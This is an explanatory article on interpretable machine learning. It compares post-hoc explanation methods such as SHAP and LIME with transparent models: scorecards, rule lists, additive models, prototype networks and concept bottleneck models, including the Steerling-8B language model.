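Defenders of SHAP cite its usefulness in thousands of studies, but Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and want researchers to reassess the most important conclusions drawn from it. A better defence is that trained classifiers are rarely as erratic as the ones in the proofs. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) partly supports this. Across many good models of Californian house prices, a rank-based measure of faithfulness averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME, where random attributions would score about 0. On wine quality, the averages were only 0.29 and 0.31. The explanations were informative in both cases, but a user who saw only the explanation couldn't have told how faithful it was.

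*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines what researchers conclude from explanations in 150 business papers that used LIME or SHAP, 109 of them in leading journals. In 42% of the 150 papers, researchers drew conclusions about the data, such as that a feature makes hotel guests more satisfied, although the methods explain only the model.

Ragodos and colleagues tested such conclusions on simulated data in which every feature had a simple linear effect. The explanations often got even the direction of the effects wrong, including when the model was accurate and the features were independent. For SHAP, part of the reason is that it compares each person with the average, so someone who is below average on a feature that always helps gets a negative value for it. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average reduced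 the errors but did not eliminate them.

They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses and other methods to test them. Günther and colleagues likewise accept explanations as a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, where a false lead does little harm. For example, LIME's lists suggested that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, but only the test on new web pages established that it would fail elsewhere.

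## Models that can be read directly: scorecards, trees and additive models

Anyone with the lender's formula can work out an applicant's score, and how a change in her income or debt would affect it, without LIME or SHAP. The formula is transparent by construction. Developers get such models by restricting training to forms that people can read. According to Rudin, the right restriction depends on the field, such as a limit on the number of features or a rule that the score can't fall as income rises. The main families for data in tables are scorecards, rule lists, decision trees and additive models.

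### Three senses of transparency

Lipton separates three properties that people have in mind when they call a model transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can run the whole model by hand in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning of its own, such as a question in a tree about whether blood pressure is above 150.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton notes that nobody can guarantee in advance that the usual methods for training deep networks will work on a new problem.

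A model can have some of these properties without the others. Computing one prediction of a linear model with 10,000 features by hand would take about 28 hours at ten seconds per multiplication, and nobody could keep all the weights in mind. But each weight still has a meaning if its feature does, and the training is well understood.

A tree of depth 30 can have over a billion leaves, yet a single decision takes at most 30 questions. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. An applicant could check her own path through such a tree, but a regulator could not review every path. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees to keep them simulatable, and *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very long collections of simple rules.

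A model with readable rules can still be hard to understand if its inputs are hard to interpret. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, describes a tree of depth 3 that recognises handwritten digits from the brightness of 784 pixels. Its rules are easy to follow, but each tests a single pixel, and it isn't clear why the tree uses those pixels. A tree of the same size that used features such as the number of corners was easier to understand, though less accurate.

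So a small model isn't necessarily transparent, and neither is a model with published code. Publishing the code removes the secrecy but doesn't simplify the model, so anyone could download a forest of 1,000 trees and still be unable to follow its decisions.

A post-hoc explanation doesn't make a model transparent, even if it reproduces the model's predictions well. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could match most of the predictions even though the original model never uses race. A transparent model can be read directly, so it doesn't need a surrogate that might differ from it.

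### Scorecards

A scorecard gives each feature a small whole number of points, and a table converts the total into a risk. CHADS₂ estimates the risk of stroke for people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. The risk runs from 1.9% for no points to 18.2% for six. A 78-year-old woman with diabetes has two points and a risk of 4.0%. With an earlier stroke as well, she would have four points and a risk of 8.5%.

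A panel of experts chose those points. Other developers fit a logistic regression and round its weights, which can distort them badly. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, give the example of weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The most important feature then counts no more than either of the next two, and the other three drop out. Doubling the weights before rounding gives 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, which preserves more of the proportions. Each point must then count for half as much in the risk table.

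Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, introduced RiskSLIM, which skips the rounding and searches for the best whole numbers directly. It minimises

average logistic loss + C₀ × (number of features used)

The logistic loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the outcome that occurred. C₀ sets how much fit the user will give up to remove one feature. The points usually have to lie between −5 and 5, and users can add their own constraints, such as a maximum number of features.

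With 20 features and 11 possible point values for each, there are more than 10²⁰ scorecards. RiskSLIM replaces the loss with a simpler function that is never higher, and discards any group of scorecards for which even this optimistic estimate is worse than the best card found so far. Once it has examined or discarded every card, it has proved that no other card that meets the requirements does better on the training data. If the best card is still poor, the user knows that the problem is the strict requirements rather than the search. On artificial data with 20 features and 50,000 examples, however, RiskSLIM took nine minutes to get within 10% of the optimum and 234 minutes to reach it.

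FasterRisk gives up the proof of optimality and finishes within minutes. It first finds a good set of a few features with ordinary decimal weights, then looks for other sets that do almost as well. For each set, it tries a range of multipliers and rounds the weights one at a time, choosing the direction that harms the fit least. The user gets many cards to choose from. Here are two for estimating whether a breast lesion is malignant, from data on patients who had biopsies:

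| Feature | Points on card 1 | Points on card 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Oval shape | −2 | not used |
| Irregular shape | 4 | 4 |
| Circumscribed (sharply defined) margin | −5 | −5 |
| Spiculated (spiky) margin | 2 | 2 |
| Aged 45 or over | not used | 1 |
| Aged 60 or over | 3 | 3 |

| Total points | −5 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk on card 1 | 10.6% | 22.8% | 35.2% | 42.4% | 50.0% | 57.6% | 64.8% |
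| Risk on card 2 | 7.3% | 16.9% | 27.8% | 34.6% | 42.1% | 50.0% | 57.9% |

The cards are almost equally good at ranking new patients. The chance that a malignant lesion scores higher than a benign one is 0.853 for card 1 and 0.859 for card 2. But for a 62-year-old with an oval lesion and neither type of margin, card 1 gives 1 point and a risk of 42.4%, while card 2 gives 4 points and a risk of 57.9%. This is another example of the Rashomon effect, but here a doctor can see that the cards differ in how they score oval shapes and ages from 45, and can judge which card makes more medical sense.

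### Rule lists and trees

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this one for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
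3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

The list looks like a rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by minimising

share of training examples misclassified + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point.

Trying every list is impractical, since 100 candidate rules can form more than nine billion lists of five. CORELS avoids most of this work with lower bounds. Once it has chosen the first few rules of a list, their mistakes are final, because later rules apply only to people the earlier ones did not cover. The sum of the mistakes and the penalty so far is therefore a lower bound on the total for any completed version of the list.

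Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and a 32% error, which gives an objective value of 0.35 (0.32 plus 0.01 per rule). A partial list whose two rules already misclassify 34% of all the examples will have a value of at least 0.36, so CORELS drops it and everything that begins with it. If the two rules misclassify 32.5%, the lower bound is only 0.345, but a third rule would add 0.01 and take it past 0.35, so CORELS can stop extending that list too.

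Other bounds rule out more lists. Every rule in an optimal list must apply to at least a share λ of the examples, or the list would be better without it. When two partial lists contain the same rules in a different order, CORELS extends only the more accurate one. On datasets with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of people, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes. An optimal list has the lowest cost on the training data for the chosen λ and candidate rules, but isn't guaranteed to make the best predictions for new people.

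Trees pose a similar but harder problem. Standard programs build a tree greedily, choosing the best first question and then the best next one, without reconsidering earlier choices. Suppose the correct answer is yes when exactly one of two features is present, and all four combinations are equally common. A tree that asks about both features classifies everyone correctly, but asking about either one alone still leaves half the people misclassified, so a greedy program may stop without asking about either.

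*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (Lin, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) presents GOSDT, which minimises a tree's error plus λ for each leaf. With λ = 0.01, this total is 0.51 for the single leaf in this example and 0.04 for the four-leaf tree. GOSDT uses bounds like those of CORELS to discard partial trees. It also identifies each subproblem by the people who reach it. If asking about income and then debt leads to the same group as asking about debt and then income, GOSDT solves the rest of the tree for that group only once.

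Numerical features make the search much larger, because every gap between two values in the data is a possible cut-off. Some programs skip any gap between neighbouring examples with the same outcome, but Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut reduces the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the values. With pairs of features included, its general form is

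g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

For a yes/no classifier, E[y] is the probability of a yes, and g usually converts it to log-odds. β₀ is a constant, fᵢ is the curve for feature i, and fᵢⱼ is a table of adjustments for features i and j. Users can plot each curve as a line and each table as a heat map. To explain a decision, they look up the applicant's values on each plot and add the results.

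The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a type of additive model from Microsoft, learns its curves from many small trees. Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2026), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, describe the steps:

1. Sort each feature's values into bins, and start with the same prediction for everyone.
2. Fit a small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, and add a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve.
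3. Recalculate the errors and do the same for the next feature, and so on through all of them.
4. Repeat the cycle many times, until the predictions stop improving.
5. Use the remaining errors to find pairs of features that matter together, and train the model again with those pairs included.

Training can take up to ten thousand cycles, according to Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*. Each tree uses a single feature or a chosen pair, so the software can merge all the trees for a feature into one curve. By default, it also trains several versions on different samples of the data and averages their curves. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) point out in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* that the finished model is a set of lookup tables.

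The small steps affect how correlated features share credit. Suppose two features are exact copies, and the software measures fit by squared error. If each tree's output counted in full, the feature fitted first would get the whole effect. If only 1% of each output counts, the first feature gets 1% of the effect, the second gets 1% of what is left, and so on. They end up with 50.25% and 49.75% of the effect.

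The training method produces that split, and other splits would fit the data equally well. If A and C are equal for every applicant, as in the earlier example, the lender could replace 0.3A in its formula with 0.8A − 0.5C without changing any real applicant's score. The new formula subtracts points for a long credit history, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that people with long histories repay less often.

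An EBM isn't fully transparent in Lipton's three senses. With 20 features it can have 20 curves and 190 pair tables, too many to keep in mind, though each can be clear on its own. The theory of its training is also incomplete. Krúpová and colleagues report that the procedure converges on the training data for the usual loss functions, but only without the averaging over samples used in the standard software.

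Some models that look like black boxes can be rewritten as additive models. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, show that a set of boosted trees is exactly equivalent to a sum of one-feature curves and two-feature tables if no tree is more than two questions deep. This holds for any number of trees, because each path to a leaf involves at most two features. They also recommend forcing some curves to only rise or only fall, so that noise in the data can't make a credit score fall as income rises.

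### The lender's formula and its explanations

The lender's formula, 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.3AB, is an additive model with one pair term. Here g is the identity, so the terms add up to the probability itself. The formula can also be written as a scorecard that starts at 2 points and adds 3 for steady income, 1 for low debt and 3 more for having both, with each point worth 10 percentage points. It can also be drawn as a tree with four leaves, one for each combination of A and B.

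The table compares the formula with the LIME and SHAP explanations of the applicant with all three advantages. The last two columns give the answers that someone would get by treating the explanations as formulas:

| Question | Lender's formula | LIME, equal weights | SHAP, all-zero reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is her score? | 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.9 |
| How far would it fall without steady income? | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
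| How far would it fall without low debt? | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| How far would it fall without both? | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| What would someone with only low debt score? | 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.45 |

A reader can answer all these questions from the formula, but neither method is guaranteed to answer them all. The formula also shows that credit history doesn't affect any applicant's result, which an attribution of zero for one applicant can't establish.

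Reading the formula takes some care too, because it can be written in several ways:

| Formula | Compared with | Steady income's own term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.3AB | An applicant with neither advantage | 0.3 |
| 0.475 + 0.45(A − ½) + 0.25(B − ½) + 0.3(A − ½)(B − ½) | The average applicant | 0.45 |
| 0.9 − 0.6(1 − A) − 0.4(1 − B) + 0.3(1 − A)(1 − B) | An applicant with both | 0.6 |

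Each applicant gets the same score from all three. But someone who looked only at the income plot, and ignored the pair, would see a different effect of income in each. Krúpová and colleagues warn that a feature's curve can change in this way when a developer adds pairs to a model.

Yang and colleagues choose one version with a procedure called purification. It moves the average of each row and column of a pair's table into the single-feature curves until every row and column averages zero. If half the applicants have each advantage, this gives the middle formula. If 80% had low debt, it would give steady income an effect of 0.54 instead of 0.45. The choice of population therefore changes an additive model's plots, just as it changes SHAP values. The model's scores stay the same, and a reader who has all the terms can convert one version into another.

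### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable curves comes from a medical model that had learned a true but dangerous pattern. Rich Caruana (2017) recounts that in the mid-1990s he and other researchers compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. About 10% of patients died. Doctors could treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, but the researchers chose to use logistic regression on patients instead.

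The reason was that another program had learned a rule from the same data that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because they tended to seek help sooner and because doctors, who considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had kept their death rate low.

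The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers couldn't see what else it had learned. About two decades later, Caruana, Koch and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using an additive model that included pairs of features. The model had 56 components, according to *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018). The plot for asthma showed at a glance that the model lowered the predicted risk for asthmatics.

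Other plots revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. A history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk, presumably because those patients got prompt care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the researchers believe the old neural network had learned these patterns too. The rule-learning program had not produced rules about them, so there had been no warning.

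Ordinary testing would not have caught any of this. The held-out patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model scored better on them if it gave asthmatics a low risk. Caruana (2022) notes in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the same model would be good for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment.

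Repairing an additive model can be simple, because each curve is separate. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes an edit that sets the asthma term to average risk and leaves the other terms unchanged. This is a cautious choice, since asthmatics' risk should arguably be above average. Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be less reliable, because correlated features such as an obstructed airway could take over part of its effect.

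The age curve also had faults. *GAM Changer* (2021), which introduced an editing tool for additive models, points out that the predicted chance of death jumped by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, and that patients over 100 had a lower predicted risk than those 20 years younger. In its hypothetical repair, a user replaces the jump with a straight line from 81 to 87. A smooth curve is closer to what doctors expect, but it isn't necessarily right. Finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments and analysis.

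*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* suggests adding a missing feature that is closely correlated with asthma, then retraining the model. If the data included earlier treatment, for example, the new model would probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk. The sign of a curve can therefore depend on which other features the developer includes.

Lipton gives flu vaccination as another example. Suppose vaccination halves the risk of flu for everyone, from 20% to 10% for old people and from 4% to 2% for young people. If 80% of the old and 20% of the young get vaccinated, and the groups are the same size, then 8.4% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 7.2% of the unvaccinated. A model without age would give vaccination a weight that makes it look harmful, and a model with age would give it a protective one. Each weight would describe its model exactly. Angelino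 and colleagues say their rule lists are also only for prediction and can't be used to make policy, because they aren't causal models.

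## Neural networks designed to show their reasons

A scorecard is readable because each of its features means something by itself. But a photograph reaches the classifier as thousands of pixel values, and nobody could learn much from a curve showing how the score depends on one of them. In text, the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. For images and text, developers therefore let a neural network turn the raw input into something people can recognise, and restrict how the network uses the result. Prototype networks compare parts of an image with parts of training images. Concept bottleneck models first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predict the answer from those.

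### Comparing patches with training photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced a prototype network called ProtoPNet and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. The layers of a standard image network convert the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell holds a list of at least 128 numbers describing that part of the picture.
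2. ProtoPNet compares the cells with its prototypes, ten for each species. A prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of one training photograph.
3. For each prototype, it finds the closest cell and converts the squared distance d² into a similarity score, log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)], where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite.
4. For each species, it multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

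In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a stored head of its own species and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Ignoring ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. In another example, a red-bellied woodpecker's head scored 6.499 against a stored woodpecker head, and its wing scored 4.392 against a stored wing. If both weights were 1, their value at the start of training, the two scores would add 10.9 to the total for that species. ProtoPNet classified the woodpecker correctly, and a user can see each pair of patches and its score.

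During the first stage of training, a prototype is only a list of numbers. Two extra penalties encourage the network to place at least one patch of each photograph close to a prototype of its own species, and to keep all its patches away from the prototypes of other species. The program then replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so there is always a real patch to show. Finally, it adjusts the weights between prototypes and species, pushing those between a prototype and other species towards zero. This discourages reasoning such as "it is a crow because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

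LIME also highlights patches, but it chooses them by fitting a second model afterwards. ProtoPNet's similarity scores are the numbers from which it calculates its answer. This had a modest effect on accuracy, as Chen and colleagues found by adding prototypes to six standard networks:

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
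| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Adding the totals from three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but gave users 30 prototypes per species to look at. These figures are for photographs cropped to the bird. On full photographs, three ProtoPNets scored between 72.7% and 75.7% individually and 80.8% together.

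### Predicting concepts before the answer

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two parts. The first predicts a set of named concepts from the image, and the second predicts the answer from the concept scores alone. To build such a model, a developer resizes one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, then trains each unit to match labels supplied by people. Only the training images need these labels.

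One of their models graded the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. As a simplified example, suppose that the second half is

grade = 0.5 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs

and that each concept also runs from 0 to 3. The first half gives both concepts a 2, so the grade is 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, and the grade falls to 1. Her correction takes full effect because the x-ray can influence the grade only through the concepts.

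For x-rays, the second half of Koh and colleagues' model was a small neural network with three layers. A radiologist can change its ten inputs and see how the output changes, but she can't read a formula from it. For birds, the second half was a single linear layer that took 112 attributes as inputs. This layer is readable in principle, but it has 22,400 weights for the 200 species.

The table compares these models with an ordinary network. The x-ray column gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical error in the grade:

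| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, halves trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Concept bottleneck, halves trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Using the concepts did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, and one version needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On birds, accuracy was lower than the ordinary network's. Recovering the concepts from an ordinary network afterwards worked less well. The recovered bird attributes were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

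Koh and colleagues then simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the data. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Correcting bird attributes also helped, but a large improvement required correcting several groups of them. The simulated expert was always right, so the results don't show how much corrections from real radiologists would help.

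Concepts can also make a classifier less reliant on misleading backgrounds, the problem that led the classifier in the LIME paper to label a husky a wolf. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of scene for training and changed the scenes for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Different species share attributes such as black wings, so each attribute appeared against many backgrounds during training and was less tied to any one of them.

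A more recent design, *Chat-CBM* (2025), replaces the second half with a language model, which receives the concepts in words and a shortlist of possible classes. Users can add or remove concepts as well as correct their scores. But they can't follow the final step, because it now takes place inside the language model.

### When "similar" means something else

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers must verify that a model is inherently interpretable and can't assume it from the model's design. ProtoPNet's explanation, for instance, is that one patch looks like another. But the network measures the distance between two lists of numbers, and a small distance doesn't guarantee that people would see a resemblance.

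*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can disagree with what a person would call similar. Specially crafted noise could distort the scores, and so could the artefacts of JPEG compression, which ordinary software leaves in photographs. The resulting decision could be incoherent, yet a user could check every multiplication and addition in it and find no mistake, because the fault lies in the similarity scores.

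Even a real resemblance can be ambiguous, since two patches may match in colour, shape or texture. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) therefore show several training patches for each prototype. If the patches have only a shade of blue in common, the user can infer that the prototype represents that colour. The extra patches make a prototype easier to interpret, but the network still compares internal numbers. The modified networks were about as accurate as the originals.

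The highlighted location can mislead too. To show which part of a photograph matched, ProtoPNet enlarges its 7-by-7 map of similarity scores to the size of the image and draws a box around the top 5% of pixels. But each cell's score is computed after many layers have mixed information from neighbouring areas, so a cell at the position of a bird's head can depend on pixels well outside the box.

*Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023) proposes correcting the misalignment during training. The network processes each image twice, once whole and once with everything outside the highlighted area masked, and training penalises any difference between the similarity scores. The network also trains on partly masked images, which should make it less likely to react to the mask itself, as classifiers can when LIME covers patches.

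### When a concept score carries more than its name

Suppose a bird classifier gives "black wings" a score of 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for blackbirds. Both scores correctly indicate black wings, but the second half of the model can use the difference between them to tell the species apart. Mahinpei and co-authors described this problem, called concept leakage, in 2021. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Even if the model reports exactly how much such a concept contributed, a reader will misunderstand what contributed, because the concept's name describes only part of what it encodes.

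Training both halves together encourages leakage, because any extra information in the scores can improve the final answer. A setting called λ determines how much the concepts' accuracy counts. Margeloiu and co-authors, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), acknowledge that their results depend heavily on λ. They used 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds, the same values Koh and colleagues had used.

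A network can predict concepts accurately and still give a misleading explanation. In the bird data, every training photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so a crow is labelled as having black wings even when its wings are hidden. A network can get that label right by recognising the species first and inferring the wing colour from it, whereas the explanation suggests that it used the wing colour to identify the species.

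Correcting concepts is a better test. When Koh and colleagues trained an x-ray model with λ = 0.01, giving it the true concept values made its grades slightly less accurate. They attribute this to concept scores poorly aligned with the real concepts. Leakage would have the same effect, because replacing a score with the true value removes any other information the second half of the model had been using.

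One remedy is to train the second half on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use anything else in the scores. On x-rays, the model trained this way was the most accurate of the three versions once all ten concepts were set to their true values. The drawback was a higher error on birds, 24.0% instead of 19.9%.

The concepts may also be too few for the task. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that a strict bottleneck often loses accuracy because it discards useful information that no concept covers. Some designs add a second, unnamed channel for this information and use adversarial training to remove anything related to the concepts from it. Without this training, a radiologist could delete a bone spur from the concepts while the unnamed channel still passed it on.

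Labels can be wrong from the start, especially when developers use other models to produce them. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) tested three models that process both images and text on copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red. All three made many mistakes when ranking the copies by redness, and two sometimes changed their answer when the order of a pair was reversed. For the worst of the three, the researchers matched each copy to the nearest of a series of reference images already sorted by redness. This produced a perfect ranking without retraining, so the model's internal numbers already contained the right information.

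### Language models with a readable layer

Researchers have adapted concept bottlenecks to text, often using a language model to propose the concepts. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes that many of these systems have a single concept stage near the output, and proposes bottlenecks at several layers instead. Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a concept-bottleneck language model with 8 billion parameters. It has over 33,000 named concepts, ranging from broad subjects to tones such as sarcasm. The team had a language model tag 44 million passages, then merged the tags into a library of concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text, over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

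In most language models, the last layer converts a list of numbers h into a score for every possible next token. Steerling-8B first writes h as a sum:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the contribution of the named concepts, u is the contribution of about 101,000 unnamed concepts the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. The last layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the three contributions. Unlike SHAP values, these contributions come directly from the model's own calculation.

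The exactness proves little, however, because ε is defined as whatever the concepts leave over, so the equation would hold for any concepts. The important thing is how much ends up in each part. Madsen and colleagues used several training penalties to keep ε small, and found that the concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions, or 89% after the model learned to follow instructions. These figures combine named and unnamed concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction a person could read. Removing ε would have raised the figure to 100%, but in a trial it worsened the model too much.

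Steerling-8B can list the concepts that contributed most to each passage it writes. It can also show which words of the prompt mattered and retrieve similar passages from the training data, though similarity doesn't prove that those passages caused the output. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept. When Madsen and colleagues strengthened random concepts, another language model rated the results out of 2, giving 1.25 for the presence of the concept and 1.06 for quality.

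The table gives average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B and other small open models, before and after training to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Steerling-8B is roughly level with the two oldest models and well behind the others, especially after instruction training. All of these models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The comparison doesn't isolate how much the concepts reduce performance, because the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues measured this more directly by training smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small,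 fixed effect on how performance improves with scale. They think a frontier-grade version is feasible, but this extrapolates well beyond the models they trained.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* tested how closely Steerling-8B's predictions depend on its named concepts. About 500 of them accounted for nearly all of a prediction's response to small changes inside the model. The same kind of test on another language model, Qwen2.5, found that its predictions were largely independent of its written reasoning. But 500 concepts are too many for a person to review, and the test excluded Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts. Restricting the model to 16 concepts made its predictions worse.

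A second experiment, on small language models trained on simple stories with 623 concepts, shows what the remainder does:

- With named concepts alone, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was more than ten times that of an ordinary model.
- An unrestricted remainder closed most of that gap, but changing a concept then had only about a third as much effect on the predictions.
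- The models with a remainder detected concepts just as accurately, so a test of concept accuracy would not have revealed the loss of control.

The paper's own design stops the remainder from interfering with the part that uses concepts. It had the lowest perplexity of the four concept-based models, and changing a concept had about twice as much effect as with an unrestricted remainder. But when the researchers switched off the remainder, perplexity rose to about the level of the model with concepts alone, so most of the design's fluency came from outside the named concepts.

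### The layers underneath

In all these designs, people can read only the last part of the calculation. The concept module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and most of the rest belong to ordinary layers that compute h. A user can learn that the concept "sports" raised a word's score, but not how those layers detected sports in the text. ProtoPNet's grid and the x-ray model's concept scores also come from ordinary image networks. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the entire model is understandable.

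How much this matters depends on whether people can check the intermediate result themselves. A radiologist can look for a bone spur on the x-ray, so she doesn't need to know how the network found it. She can't check the distance between two lists of numbers this way, and a reader can't check an unnamed concept. Even when a concept has a name, the unit that represents it matches that concept only as well as it was trained to. The unit for bone spurs could respond to something else in images from another hospital, and an engineer who wanted to know why would need a post-hoc method to explain the concept score.

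## The argument for using transparent models, and what they cost in accuracy

A lender that doubts its LIME and SHAP explanations could give up its black box and switch to a scorecard or an additive model. Rudin argues that everyone who makes high-stakes decisions should do this, including courts and hospitals. Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If an explanation matched a black box on every input, people could use the explanation as the model and discard the black box. So whenever the black box is really needed, a simpler explanation of it must be wrong for some inputs.
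2. In high-stakes decisions, wrong explanations cause serious harm.
3. For most of these decisions, a transparent model of about the same accuracy exists, and developers can find it.
4. Therefore they should use the transparent model.

The claim about accuracy matters most because a less accurate model also does harm. A transparent model that is one percentage point less accurate makes 1,000 more mistakes in every 100,000 decisions.

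### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

An explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, as Rudin points out, and the user doesn't know which explanations to distrust. An explanation can be perfect if a complicated model computes something simple. For example, if a forest of 1,000 trees gave every applicant the same score as the formula 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.3AB, the formula would explain the forest perfectly. The lender could then use the formula instead of the forest, as Rudin recommends.

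The premise fits LIME, whose surrogate imitates the classifier, better than it fits SHAP. SHAP values can be exactly right, but they leave a lot out, since two lenders' different formulas can produce the same values. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that a network relied on. In her example, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

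The philosopher Will Fleisher objects that an account can be false in places and still provide understanding, as many scientific models do. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. This is false of every real gas, yet the law helps explain why heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside. A linear surrogate that ignores a minor interaction could be useful in the same way. But chemists know that the gas law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures. LIME users rarely know when a surrogate will break down, since even one that fits well can leave out an important interaction.

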